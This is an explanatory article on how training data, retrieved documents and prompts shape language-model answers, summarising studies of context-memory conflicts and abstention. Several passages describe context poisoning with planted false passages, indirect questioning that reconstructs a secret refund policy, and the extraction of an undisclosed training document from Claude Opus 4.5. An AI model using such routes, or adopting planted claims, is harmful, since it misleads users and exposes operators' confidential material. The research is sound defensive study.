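# How knowledge access and context provision shape language model outputs

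## What a language model knows when it answers, and how that can be changed

A large language model, the kind of computer program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text by predicting what comes next, one small piece at a time. Its answer depends on what it learned in training and on the text it is given when it answers, which includes the operator's instructions, any documents, the conversation so far and the question. People change both for different purposes. A shop wants its chatbot to quote this year's prices, a game studio wants a character who does not know how the story ends, and an AI developer wants a model that cannot explain how to culture a pathogen.

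These efforts work unevenly. A model may have learned something that nobody showed it in the conversation, and it may reveal something it was instructed to withhold. Distinguishing the places where information can be stored helps explain why.

### Weights, context and the answer

Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model predicts its training text well. The weights don't change while the model answers. The facts the model can draw from them are its parametric knowledge. Tracing an answer back to the weights is hard. In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2025) compared methods that look for influential training examples with methods that look for influential neurons, and found that the two explained the same predictions differently.

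Parametric knowledge also has an end date, called the knowledge cutoff. The training data contains, or is meant to contain, nothing from after that date. According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, Claude Fable 5 learned from data up to January 2026, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 from data up to July 2025.

The context is everything the model can read when it answers. Bansal and Agarwal (2026), in *Beyond the Parameters*, define it as the visible sequence of tokens during generation, a token being a word or a piece of a word. What a model can read there is its contextual knowledge. A short formula puts weights and context together:

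y ~ p(y | s, c, q; θ)

- θ (theta) stands for the weights.
- s is the system prompt, the instructions and information that a developer or operator puts before the user's message.
- c is the supplied material: documents, tool results, stored notes, earlier conversation.
- q is the question.
- y is the answer, and p gives the probability of each possible answer. The sign ~ means "drawn from", and the vertical bar means "given".

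The model builds the answer token by token, and every token it has already written joins the text it reads for the next one. For an answer of n tokens, the probability is therefore a product:

p(y | s, c, q; θ) = p(y₁ | s, c, q; θ) × p(y₂ | s, c, q, y₁; θ) × … × p(yₙ | s, c, q, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁; θ)

The model samples y at random, so the same question can get different answers on different tries. Experimenters therefore ask each question many times and report percentages.

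The parts s, c and q reach the model as one run of tokens. Model developers mark who wrote each part and train the model to treat the parts differently. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public statement of how its models should behave, gives each message a role and ranks the roles. OpenAI's system messages outrank those of the developer who builds an application (s covers both), and the developer's messages outrank the user's. Text from tools or quotations has no authority unless a higher instruction grants it some. The model learns this ranking in training, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully follow the document. The formula itself does not prevent a sentence in c from acting as an instruction or a secret in s from appearing in y.

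### Where people can intervene

A developer can first shape what a model knows before training, by choosing the data. They can leave out a subject altogether (data filtering) or deliberately include a particular text. Anthropic did the latter with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long description of the character it wants its models to have. According to the document, it plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes the model's behavior. Choosing data is thorough but slow, because a developer who wants to change the data later has to train the model again.

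Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, changes θ at lower cost. Developers use it to teach a style or a skill, and researchers have used it to plant chosen claims by training on generated documents that treat them as true. Knowledge editing, a related technique, rewrites single facts in the weights. Both are less reliable than correcting an entry in a database. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) lists several limits: injected knowledge competes with what the model learned earlier, a model trained on "A is B" does not automatically answer that B is A, and a model recalls a fact reliably only if training presented it in varied forms. Augenstein adds that an edit can unintentionally change other knowledge and can erase rarely mentioned facts.

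Every other intervention leaves the weights alone and changes the text the model receives. The most direct is the system prompt. Anthropic publishes the system prompts it uses in its chat applications, and its *System prompts* page explains that they supply up-to-date information, such as the current date, and encourage certain behaviors. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) shows both uses. The prompt gives the model's reliable cutoff as the end of May 2026 and has a slot for today's date. It also states that Anthropic suspended access to two other models in June 2026 because of US export controls and restored it on July 1, and adds that Claude "knows about them only from this notice". Without the notice or a web search, the model could not confirm the suspension.

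A few words in s can also change how a model comes across. In *A Cracked Mirror* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026), 1,060 US adults each had five conversations with one model, either GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5. For each conversation, the system prompt assigned the model a point on a scale from 0 ("very masculine") to 6 ("very feminine"). Participants knew they were talking to an AI and rated it on the same scale after each conversation. Average ratings moved with the prompt, but less than the labels implied. Participants rated models assigned to either end of the scale as closer to the middle, and models told to be neither masculine nor feminine received a mean rating of 2.73, slightly on the masculine side of 3.

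An operator can also add to the context c by retrieving documents for a particular question, or by using a memory that carries notes from one conversation into the next. Users may have some control over what the memory keeps. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) describe a list of everything its assistant remembers, where users can edit or delete any item, and a default that keeps topics such as health and beliefs out of memory.

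The last option is to tell the model to disregard something, for example by asking it to answer as if the year were 2019, to play a person who has never heard of computers, or not to mention an earlier document. Such an instruction adds a sentence to s or q but doesn't remove the information.

### How retrieval works

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means searching a collection for relevant text and adding it to the context before the model answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name, and its outline still applies. An invented shop, for example, has a long staff handbook and a chatbot on its website. A customer writes: "I bought a kettle 20 days ago and never opened the box. Can I get my money back?"

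1. **Split.** Beforehand, the shop's software cuts the handbook into short passages. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words.
2. **Index.** A second, smaller model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with related content get similar lists, and the software stores them all.
3. **Rank.** When the question arrives, the software turns it into a vector too, scores every passage by how well the two vectors match, and keeps the best few (the "top k").
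4. **Insert.** The software joins those passages to the question. They become part of c, and the model writes its answer.

Suppose the relevant passage reads "Refunds: unused goods, within two weeks of purchase", which shares no words with the customer's question. An older kind of ranking, which scores passages by the words they share with the query, would miss it, but ranking by vectors has a fair chance of finding it. Bansal and Agarwal note that the vector method takes more computation and does worse on unfamiliar subject matter, so many systems combine the two. Which method works better depends on the questions. When Lewis and colleagues replaced their vector search with word matching, their better system's score on Natural Questions, a set of general-knowledge questions, fell from 44.0% to 31.8%. But word matching did slightly better on checking factual claims, which are full of names.

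Retrieval can fail at every step. The split may separate a rule from its exception, the ranking may favor a passage about kettles over one about refunds, and the model may read the right passage and still answer from its weights. Retrieval also takes storage and computing time. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) describes a way to reduce this overhead. A model that can see the retrieved evidence acts as teacher, and a small add-on memory learns to shift the same model's predictions when it works without the evidence. In effect, this moves knowledge out of c and back into trained numbers.

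Even with retrieval, a model's answers depend partly on its weights. When none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, the 2020 system was still right 11.8% of the time on Natural Questions. Overall, it answered 44.5% of the questions correctly, against 34.5% for a much larger model without retrieval.

### Absent, or present and off limits

Withholding information can mean two things. Let r be a fact, such as the number of days a shop gives customers to return a kettle. The fact is absent if neither the weights nor the context contain r or anything derived from it. If the shop then changed r from 14 to 30, every probability in the formula would stay the same, so no wording of q can extract r. The model may still guess correctly if the shop's terms are common, but it would make the same guess whatever the terms were.

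The fact is off limits if r is in the weights or the context and an instruction forbids the model to use or disclose it. In this case, the probabilities can depend on r. Whether the model avoids using or disclosing r depends on how well training has taught it to follow the instruction, and on whether it recognizes every question that would reveal r indirectly.

Removing a fact from the context does not remove it from the model's weights. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) describes how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document describing its core values. The document was not in the system prompt, so inspecting the prompt alone would not have shown that the model could disclose it. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used the document in training, and the model could reproduce it from its weights. The version Anthropic later published is more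 than 35,000 tokens long, over ten times the length of that model's published system prompt.

### One refund policy, four conditions

The shop from the earlier example now allows refunds on unused goods within two weeks, but until last year the limit was a month. The shop is small, and its terms are not in the model's training data. The same customer asks about the same 20-day-old kettle.

If the chatbot hasn't been given the shop's refund policy, a good answer is that it doesn't have the terms and the customer can ask at the counter or by email. Similarly, Anthropic uses the system prompt to instruct Claude Opus 5 to say it doesn't know when asked about message limits or prices, and to point to the support site. A bad answer is a fluent guess such as "yes, you have 30 days". The model has learned what shops usually do, so this is a likely continuation whether or not it is true of this shop.

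**When the correct policy is supplied**, a good answer is no, because the limit is two weeks and 20 days have passed. This is the easy condition, but models sometimes fail it by ignoring a passage that conflicts with what they learned.

**An outdated policy supplied.** The handbook in the index still allows a month, so the chatbot tells the customer yes. The answer matches c but misstates the shop's current policy. Without a date in the context, the model has no way to notice the error. With one, a good answer gives the terms and their date, and suggests checking whether they still apply. Lewis and colleagues measured how much a model's answers depend on the indexed documents. They listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked one model about them using a Wikipedia index from each date, keeping its weights the same. With the matching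 index, it correctly named 70% of the 2016 holders and 68% of the 2018 holders. With the 2018 index it named only 12% of the 2016 holders, and with the 2016 index only 4% of the 2018 holders. The part of the model that wrote the answers had just 400 million weights, very few by today's standards, so it probably had less learned knowledge that could conflict with the documents than a current model would. Even so, replacing the shop's old handbook should correct most of the answers without retraining.

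**The shop supplies the correct policy but orders the chatbot not to reveal it.** The chatbot should decline to give the terms and send the customer to the staff. It should not make up other terms or claim that it lacks the information. That claim would be a lie here, though it was the right answer when the shop had supplied no policy.

OpenAI addresses a closely related case. It compares the assistant to a customer-service agent who has studied a training manual and uses it to help customers without handing it over. In one example, a developer forbids the assistant to grant refunds, tells it to sound empathetic when it turns people down, and orders it to keep everything in the message private except the ban. Asked whether it can give refunds, the assistant should say that it can't and that in-store staff must approve them, without mentioning the instruction about empathy. In another example,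 a hidden instruction bans a particular word and the user asks whether the instructions contain it. The assistant should refuse to answer, because "yes" would reveal the secret and "no" would be false. OpenAI allows lying as a last resort, when even a refusal would expose something explicitly confidential or when a user is plainly trying to trick the assistant. These rules come from the October 2025 text. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August 2026 revision that covers, among other things, false premises and how assistants describe their own limits.

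The policy is hard to keep secret because a customer can learn it without asking for it. A helpful model would answer no to "Is it worth driving over with the kettle today?", and a few more questions with other purchase dates would reveal the exact two-week limit. OpenAI's rule therefore forbids paraphrases from which someone could reconstruct the private text, so the model has to recognize when a series of harmless questions could together reveal it.

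A transcript alone would not always tell these conditions apart. "I can't help with refund terms" might come from a chatbot that has no policy or from one that is hiding it, and a confident "yes" might come from an old handbook or from a guess. Anyone judging an attempt to control what a model says therefore has four things to find out:

1. What did people give the model, in training and in its context?
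2. What did they withhold, and did they remove it or only forbid its use?
3. What changed in the output, compared with the same model under other conditions?
4. Where did control fail: in the weights, the documents, the search, the instructions, or the model's obedience to them?

In the outdated handbook case, the fourth answer is the documents. The model did what the shop built it to do, and stricter instructions would not have helped the customer.

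## When a supplied passage contradicts what the model learned

The shop's refund terms were never in the chatbot's training data, so its weights held no competing answer. For well-known facts, a model's weights usually do hold an answer. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of a model whose training data ends before the 2026 World Cup final, and which has therefore learned that Argentina are the world champions in men's football. If a developer adds a sentence to the prompt saying that Spain beat Argentina in the final, that sentence should override the weights, but a sentence saying that the capital of Poland is London should not.

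Both are context-memory conflicts, a kind of knowledge conflict in which the context supports one answer and the weights support another. Researchers have been testing which source the model follows since 2021, and their early results contradicted each other.

### Two early findings that seemed to disagree

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) created conflicts by taking passages that contained the answer to a question and replacing every mention of that answer. The answers were people, places, organizations, dates or numbers, and the replacements were usually of the same type. In one altered passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan in April 1917. Given this passage and asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

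The models were mostly versions of T5, a text generator that the team fine-tuned to answer questions from one retrieved passage. Longpre and colleagues counted only questions that a model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage. A model fine-tuned on Natural Questions kept its original answer up to 20% of the time. One fine-tuned on NewsQA, a collection of questions about news stories, did so up to 75% of the time. Many other answers matched neither the original nor the substitute, so the team also reported a "memorization ratio" that leaves those out:

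M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of questions on which the model keeps the original answer, and p_s is the share on which it gives the substitute. If a model keeps the original answer on 20 questions out of 100, gives the substitute on 50 and says something else on 30, the ratio is 20/(20 + 50), or about 29%. On questions whose answers had appeared in the training data, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the models grew from 60 million to 11 billion weights.

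Two years later, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, came close to the opposite conclusion. They asked each of eight models a question without any passage and had it write out the background to its answer. ChatGPT then wrote a fluent passage supporting a different answer. The team discarded cases where either text failed to support its answer or where the model changed its answer after reading its own background text. Each model then chose between its remembered answer, the contradicting one and "uncertain". One of the question sets was PopQA, which has short factual questions about people, places and creative works. When given two contradicting passages and no supporting one on PopQA, ChatGPT kept its remembered answer in only 3.7% of the cases where it didn't choose "uncertain", and GPT-4 did so in 8.9%.

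Much of the gap comes from how the teams made their passages. When Xie and colleagues also tried name-swapping, their chatbots tended to keep what they had learned. Swapping a name leaves clues to the original answer in the surrounding text, which a passage written from scratch avoids. For example, one of their altered texts reads "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", and ChatGPT answered Washington D.C.

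A model also relies more on passages if its training has rewarded that. When Longpre and colleagues added name-swapped passages to the training data, the memorization ratio on training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, trained their model on several passages per question and found ratios below 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA, another question set.

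Xie and colleagues also found a limit to this deference. When the prompt contained one passage supporting the remembered answer and one contradicting it, ChatGPT kept its answer 43.0% of the time and GPT-4 65.4%. Even when two passages contradicted GPT-4's answer and only one supported it, GPT-4 kept its answer in about half the cases. They called this confirmation bias, and it matters for search assistants, which give a model several pages at once. The models in these studies are now several generations old, so the percentages are out of date, but later studies keep finding the factors the two teams identified.

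### What happens when the prompt asks for a check

*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) found that telling a model to check a passage before relying on it can make matters worse, because the prompt may also indicate which source counts for more.

The study used 3,629 English questions about dated news events. Of these, 1,827 concern events from January 2020 to April 2024, before the knowledge cutoffs of the five models that answered them. The other 1,802 concern events from November 2024 to April 2026, after the cutoffs of all six models in the study. For each question, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote three passages of similar length. The true passage supports the correct answer, the false one supports a planted wrong answer, and the insufficient one contains neither answer. The insufficient passage tests whether a model declines to answer when the evidence is missing. Each model also answered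 the same questions without a passage, which showed what it could answer on its own.

The main comparison is between two prompts, Baseline and Verify. Baseline told the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge and, if they conflicted, to give the answer it believed correct. Verify told the model to check that the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, to base its decision primarily on the passage, and to abstain (decline to answer) if the passage failed the check. Under Verify, the model could still use its own knowledge to detect obvious contradictions or unsupported claims.

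OpenAI's o4-mini changed the most. Lai and Huang had complete results for 1,825 questions about the earlier events. With the false passage and the Baseline prompt, o4-mini gave the planted answer to 618 of them (33.9%). Under Verify, that rose to 1,588 (87.0%), because the model dropped the planted answer on 6 questions and switched to it on 976 others. It had answered 707 of those 976 correctly under Baseline. For example, when asked whom Joe Biden nominated to lead the US health department in December 2020, it correctly named Xavier Becerra both without a passage and under Baseline with the false one, but under Verify it gave the planted name, Julian Castro.

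Verify also lowered accuracy with true passages, from 92.3% to 62.5% for GPT-5.1. The model lost 550 correct answers, 536 of which became abstentions. On 186 questions that GPT-5.1 had answered correctly with either passage under Baseline, it adopted the false passage's answer under Verify and abstained when given the true passage. The check offers little protection because a fluent false passage can be relevant, sufficient and consistent, which are the qualities the model is told to look for.

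The table shows how the results changed from Baseline to Verify, in percent. "Planted" is the share of planted answers that a model adopted from false passages, and "accuracy" is the share of answers that were correct when the passages were true.

| Model | Planted, before cutoff | Accuracy, before cutoff | Planted, after cutoff | Accuracy, after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 33.9 → 87.0 | 85.8 → 64.2 | 80.5 → 94.2 | 86.2 → 83.7 |
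| GPT-5.1 | 42.7 → 74.8 | 92.3 → 62.5 | 92.0 → 91.2 | 86.9 → 78.0 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 82.1 → 91.6 | 84.2 → 65.8 | 94.1 → 94.0 | 86.6 → 82.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8 → 86.8 | 82.9 → 65.0 | 88.8 → 76.9 | 82.0 → 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9 → 86.8 | 77.4 → 55.9 | 93.4 → 89.0 | 82.7 → 63.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not tested | not tested | 71.6 → 60.9 | 71.6 → 56.0 |

For events after the cutoff, the models could answer only 1.3% to 10.0% of the questions without a passage, so they had little correct knowledge for Verify to displace. Under Baseline, they already adopted most planted answers. Only o4-mini adopted more planted answers under Verify. Claude, Llama and DeepSeek adopted fewer, almost entirely because they abstained more. Of the 247 Claude answers that repeated the planted claim under Baseline but not under Verify, 243 became abstentions and 4 became correct. When the passage was true,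 Verify also turned 290 of Claude's correct answers into abstentions.

Lai and Huang compared four prompts on the 902 most recent questions to find out which part of Verify did the harm. A prompt that gave the passage priority without asking for a check raised adoption of planted answers in all five models given it. For o4-mini, the rate rose from 82.3% to 97.3%. Verify, which adds the check, produced lower rates than passage priority alone in all five models, but o4-mini's fell only to 95.6%. Llama's rate was 90.7% under Baseline, 96.7% with passage priority and 79.2% with Verify, so the check helped more than the priority rule hurt. A fourth prompt, which asked the model to weigh the passage against its own knowledge and prefer that knowledge where the passage seemed wrong, lowered o4-mini's rate to 69.0%. The prompts also differ in wording, so the comparison does not isolate the effect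 of any single instruction.

A prompt called Adversarial-Aware reversed the priority, warning that the passage might be deliberately misleading and telling the model to favor its own knowledge. On the earlier events, it restored 546 of the 552 correct answers that GPT-5.1 had changed to planted ones under Verify, and 611 of 707 for o4-mini. For the other three models, it restored between 82.5% and 94.7%. Accuracy on true passages stayed within one percentage point of Baseline.

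Even so, under Adversarial-Aware, GPT-4.1 Mini gave the planted answer to 53.5% of the questions it had answered correctly without a passage. For the 902 recent events, o4-mini's rate was 75.2%, and its accuracy on true passages dropped by 2.5 points, as much as under Verify. A warning can only make a model fall back on what it learned in training, which includes little about recent events.

One weakness of the study is that Gemini both wrote the passages and graded the answers. GPT-5.1 regraded a sample of 200 and agreed with Gemini on 92% of them, but no human checked the grades. The models saw each passage alone and without a source, so they could not give a government site more weight than an anonymous blog. The six models are also older than the ones most people use now.

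### A lone document, an earlier answer or a named source

If instructions matter this much, we should expect experiments that use different instructions to disagree. Jeripity Venkata (2026) argues in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* that researchers had been comparing three different situations, or regimes. When a model is given a single document, the outcome depends mainly on how coherent and assertive the document is. When the model has already given its own answer and is then shown a document that contradicts it, the outcome depends mainly on how well it learned the fact. When the task names the source to use, that instruction outweighs every other factor.

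He tested the account on five models with 450 PopQA questions, sorted into three groups by how many people visit the relevant Wikipedia page each month. Each contradicting document was a single sentence, such as one naming the wrong director for a film. The last two columns of the table come from a smaller run with 100 questions. Each figure is the percentage of cases in which the model gave the document's false answer.

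| Model | Document alone | After the model's own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 100 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 100 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 100 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 100 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 100 | 70.8 |

After giving its own answer, GPT-5.5 switched to the document's answer on 94.6% of the obscure facts but only 71.0% of the best-known ones. Across the five models, each unit increase in the logarithm of a page's monthly views cut the odds of following the document by 31% to 40%. A 40% cut in the odds would lower a 90% chance of following the document to about 84%.

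The earlier answer had to appear in the conversation as the model's own message. When the prompt only reported that answer with "you said", GPT-5.5 followed the document 98.2% of the time. Jeripity Venkata suggests that models like GPT-5.5 treat such a remark as more information from the user.

This paper has a single author, and some of it is rough. A program scored the answers by matching strings of at least six characters, so it could miss short surnames. Most questions concern films, books and other creative works. The experiment didn't vary the document's coherence, so the claim about lone documents rests on Longpre and Xie. The paper's safety discussion also gives GPT-5.5's 94.6% as the figure for well-known facts, but the results table lists it for obscure ones.

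Without any document, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so for many obscure facts the document probably replaced a guess rather than knowledge. The instruction to use "your own knowledge" also warned that the document might contain errors, so the last column measures the combined effect of the warning and the choice of source. DeepSeek followed the document more often under that instruction than after giving its own answer, though a quarter of its replies after giving its own answer named neither answer.

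Still, the large effect of naming a source agrees with FutureBench, where Verify favored the passage and Adversarial-Aware favored the model's knowledge.

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026) give reason in *Task Matters* to doubt that naming the source determines the outcome. They collected questions with more than one defensible answer and identified each model's consistent answer. They then gave the model a passage that agreed with that answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. If a model answered that boulders had carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible alternative was that the pull of Mars's gravity had formed them, and an absurd one was that an alien dance party had.

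When the task was only to copy a sentence from the passage, a conflict between the passage and what the model had learned did almost no harm. When the models had to answer from the passage alone, all six did worse if it contradicted what they had learned. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with agreeing ones. When GPT-5.2 had to answer from its own knowledge, its accuracy was 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an absurd one, and 33.7% with a plausible contradiction. Stronger or weaker instructions changed the scores but not this ordering.

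That 33.7% is hard to reconcile with the table above, where GPT-5.5 followed the document only 6.1% of the time when told to use its own knowledge. The studies used different models, but the difference in materials probably matters more. Sun and colleagues used whole passages, often supporting an answer that reasonable people accept, while Jeripity Venkata used one-sentence falsehoods. An instruction to disregard the context seems to work better when the context is a bare claim than when it contains an argument.

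The same interference affects models that grade other models. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o compare free-text answers with reference answers and checked 50 examples by hand. On a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the human graders agreed with each other at 0.90 and GPT-4o agreed with them at 0.79. In one case, a passage said that people can treat toothache at home, but recommended motor oil. The answer being graded repeated the passage's claims and gave the "yes" that the reference answer required, but GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous.

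### Size, familiarity and wording

Fouilhé and colleagues tested how far such findings generalize by rerunning a 2023 experiment by Yu, Merullo and Pavlick on 31 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The models had between 124 million and 32 billion weights. Each prompt made a false claim, such as that London is the capital of Poland, and then asked about it. The capitals test used 47,299 prompts covering 218 countries. Five further tests, on subjects such as which sports athletes play and who wrote particular books, came from ParaConflict, a dataset of conflicts between supplied text and what models learned.

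Larger models gave the remembered answer more often. Across all the tests, the rank correlation between size and remembered answers was 0.53, where 1 would mean that a larger model always gave more of them. Part of the reason is that small models remember less. The Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights could not name the author of any book even without a conflict, so their agreement with a false sentence is weak evidence of which source they favor.

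A country's familiarity had a less consistent effect. In 17 of the 31 models, the model chose the remembered capital over the one in the passage more often for frequently mentioned countries. In Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, this effect disappeared. Fouilhé and colleagues offer two possible explanations: these models trained on so much text that they learned even rarely mentioned countries' capitals well, or the general word counts used to measure familiarity do not match Qwen's training data. The later training that turns a raw model into an assistant also had mixed effects. It lowered the share of remembered answers by 12.7 points on average in the Qwen3 family and raised it by 20.9 in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3.

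The wording of the prompt mattered most. After the false sentence, the standard prompt was a direct question about the capital, while an alternative had the model complete the sentence "Of course, the capital of [country] is". Qwen3-14B preferred the remembered capital in 0.0% of cases with the direct question and 95.0% with the alternative. That 95-point swing is the largest in the test of all 31 models. The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 80 points, which appears to come from a separate test of how often Pythia models chose the false capital from the prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues do not know which feature of the wording is responsible. They also gave the models plain text without the formatting that chatbots use, so the swings may differ in size in a chat window.

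Adding support for the false claim had a more consistent effect. When a fluent passage of about 120 tokens replaced the single false sentence, all 31 models gave the false answer more often, by a median of 19 points. This fits what Xie and colleagues found with coherent passages. Repeating the false sentence was also effective. With one extra copy, every Pythia model chose the false capital in 85% to 97% of cases.

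Even text unrelated to the question can interfere with recall. Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT a single irrelevant passage with questions it had earlier answered firmly from memory. It repeated its remembered answer only 9.8% of the time and chose "uncertain" 72.0% of the time. They counted abstaining as correct when no passage supported an answer, so ChatGPT's result may partly reflect compliance with the task. That explanation doesn't fit Llama 2 7B, which gave an answer drawn from the irrelevant text 92.4% of the time. Jeripity Venkata cites work by Cheng and colleagues (2024) in which six models did not use what they had learned in over 60% of cases after reading unrelated context.

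In other experiments, the effect of irrelevant text varies by model. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted 128 tokens about plant cells between the false sentence and the question. This raised Pythia-2.8B's rate of false answers from 29% to 93%, but lowered the rate by 38.8 percentage points in the 3-billion-parameter base version of Ministral-3. Irrelevant text changes how much a model relies on the passage versus what it learned, but nobody can yet predict the direction of the change for a given model.

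What a model has learned also affects how well it reasons about a passage. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 questions about each of 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous topics. They then replaced the names, dates and numbers with invented ones, keeping the structure of the text and the reasoning intact. All nine models did worse on reasoning questions about the invented versions, and one model's score fell by 15.7 points on one type of question. Yet when the models failed, they rarely gave the answer that was true of the real topic. A model can read familiar material better without reciting the fact it remembers, so counting remembered answers underestimates the influence of what it learned.

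### What happens inside the network

Researchers have looked for the parts of a network that carry information from each source. Their main candidates are attention heads, small components in every layer that bring information from earlier words to the position where the model is writing. Jin and colleagues (2024), as summarized by Jeripity Venkata, found heads that mainly carry recalled facts ("memory heads") and heads that mainly carry information from the supplied text ("context heads"). If the division were clean, a developer could favor one source by weakening the other's heads.

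Attention heads don't divide cleanly into those that supply what the model learned (memory heads) and those that draw on the passage. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), who built ParaConflict, found that a head can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, as Fouilhé and colleagues report. The labels describe what a head mostly does, so a memory head may also pass on words from the passage, and a different passage can change which contribution is larger. Li and colleagues also found that the effect of adjusting several heads together is not the sum of their separate effects. Adjusting a single head is therefore an unreliable way to make a model rely on its documents.

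Jeripity Venkata also describes work by Zhongxiang Sun and colleagues (2025) on the feed-forward modules, which process each position separately and can add learned facts so strongly that they overwrite what the attention heads copied from the context.

Fouilhé and colleagues looked at when the answer becomes visible. They used the logit lens, a method that takes the network's intermediate state after each layer and converts it into word probabilities, as if the remaining layers did not exist. At layer ℓ they computed

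Δ_ℓ = log P(capital in the prompt) − log P(remembered capital)

A positive value means that the state favors the answer from the context, and a negative value means that it favors the answer from memory. In every model family, the two answers separated decisively only in the second half of the network. Earlier layers may still play a part in the choice, because they may already hold the relevant information in a form that the logit lens cannot decode.

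### Faithfulness or gullibility

Researchers disagree about whether a model should follow the passage, and they score the same behavior in opposite ways. Longpre and colleagues treat the substituted answer as ideal and attribute hallucinations, meaning answers the text doesn't support, to reliance on memory. FutureBench counts the factual answer as correct, even when the prompt gives the passage priority. A model that repeats a passage's claim that the US is fighting Taiwan would therefore be faithful by Longpre and colleagues' standard but misled by FutureBench's.

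There are practical reasons for a model to be faithful to the supplied passage. Facts change, and a model that keeps its learned answer cannot be corrected without more training. An answer that follows the passage is also easier to check, because the reader can open the source. For events after the training cutoff, the passage may be the model's only source.

The argument against this deference is that it also helps anyone who can get a false claim into the context, whether through a web page, a hijacked tool or a system prompt. Xie and colleagues describe it as a coin with two sides for this reason. Longpre and colleagues themselves make an exception when a passage gives a person's name where a date belongs, accepting that the model may have good reason to doubt it.

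Whether a model should follow a passage that contradicts what it learned depends largely on who vouches for the passage. A shop that maintains its own handbook has good reason to want its chatbot to follow it, while an assistant that reads the open web should be less ready to accept what it finds, at least on subjects its training covered well. The passage alone is often not enough for the model to distinguish these situations, because a genuine update and a well-written falsehood both contradict what it learned. Whoever writes the instructions usually knows more about where the text came from, and the results from FutureBench suggest that including this information can change the answer.

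A model can also report the disagreement. Xie and colleagues recommend that search assistants cite their sources and leave the judgment to the user, and some of the tasks in *Task Matters* require a model to present both answers. Models do not reliably do this, even when a prompt invites it. Lai and Huang took 31 questions that o4-mini had answered correctly both without a passage and under Baseline, but incorrectly under Verify. They asked it to state what it knew, assess whether the passage agreed, and then answer. It gave the false answer on 27 of the 31, and its replies did not mention its earlier answer or point out any conflict.

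## How retrieved documents change whether a model answers, abstains or refuses

A retrieved passage may also fail to answer the question. If the customer with the kettle asks whether the shop refunds delivery charges, and the search finds only the passage about unused goods, the chatbot should abstain because it lacks the information. It should refuse a request for help with a crime because the request is harmful.

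Abstentions and refusals can look alike, since both may begin with "I can't help with that". Whether a model should abstain depends on what its documents contain, but it should refuse a harmful request whatever the search returns. In experiments, adding documents has changed both decisions, often for the worse.

### When the context is enough

To judge whether a model should have abstained, we need to know whether it had enough information to answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context C as sufficient for a question Q if and only if some answer A′ is plausible for Q given the information in C.

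"Plausible" means that A′ is the right kind of answer, such as a place if the question asks where someone was born. It doesn't have to be true, so the shop's outdated handbook counts as sufficient context even though its answer, that the customer has a month to return the kettle, is wrong. Joren and colleagues chose this definition partly so that software can apply it to new questions without knowing the correct answers.

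One example asks which country Ali lives in. A context containing only "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend makes it sufficient, because no train runs from Texas to France. The reader may combine facts in this way but may not supply missing ones. For example, knowing that Bob's mother was born in New York is not enough to determine where Bob was born.

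The team labeled 115 pairs of questions and contexts by hand and tested whether a model could reproduce the labels. They chose hard cases, in which the text often mentions a name from the question without answering it. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched 93% of the labels. Checking whether the text contains the correct answer matched 81%, but this method only works when the answer is already known.

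Joren and colleagues used this automatic rater to classify the contexts in three standard question sets. In Musique, where each question requires several facts, 55.4% of the contexts were insufficient. Some errors that people blame on a model misreading its context are therefore due to information missing from that context.

### Fewer abstentions, and not always better answers

Models abstained less often when given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Part of this drop is expected, because retrieval is meant to supply information the model lacks. Gemini's 100% rate was on FreshQA, whose questions have answers that change over time, so abstaining without documents was reasonable.

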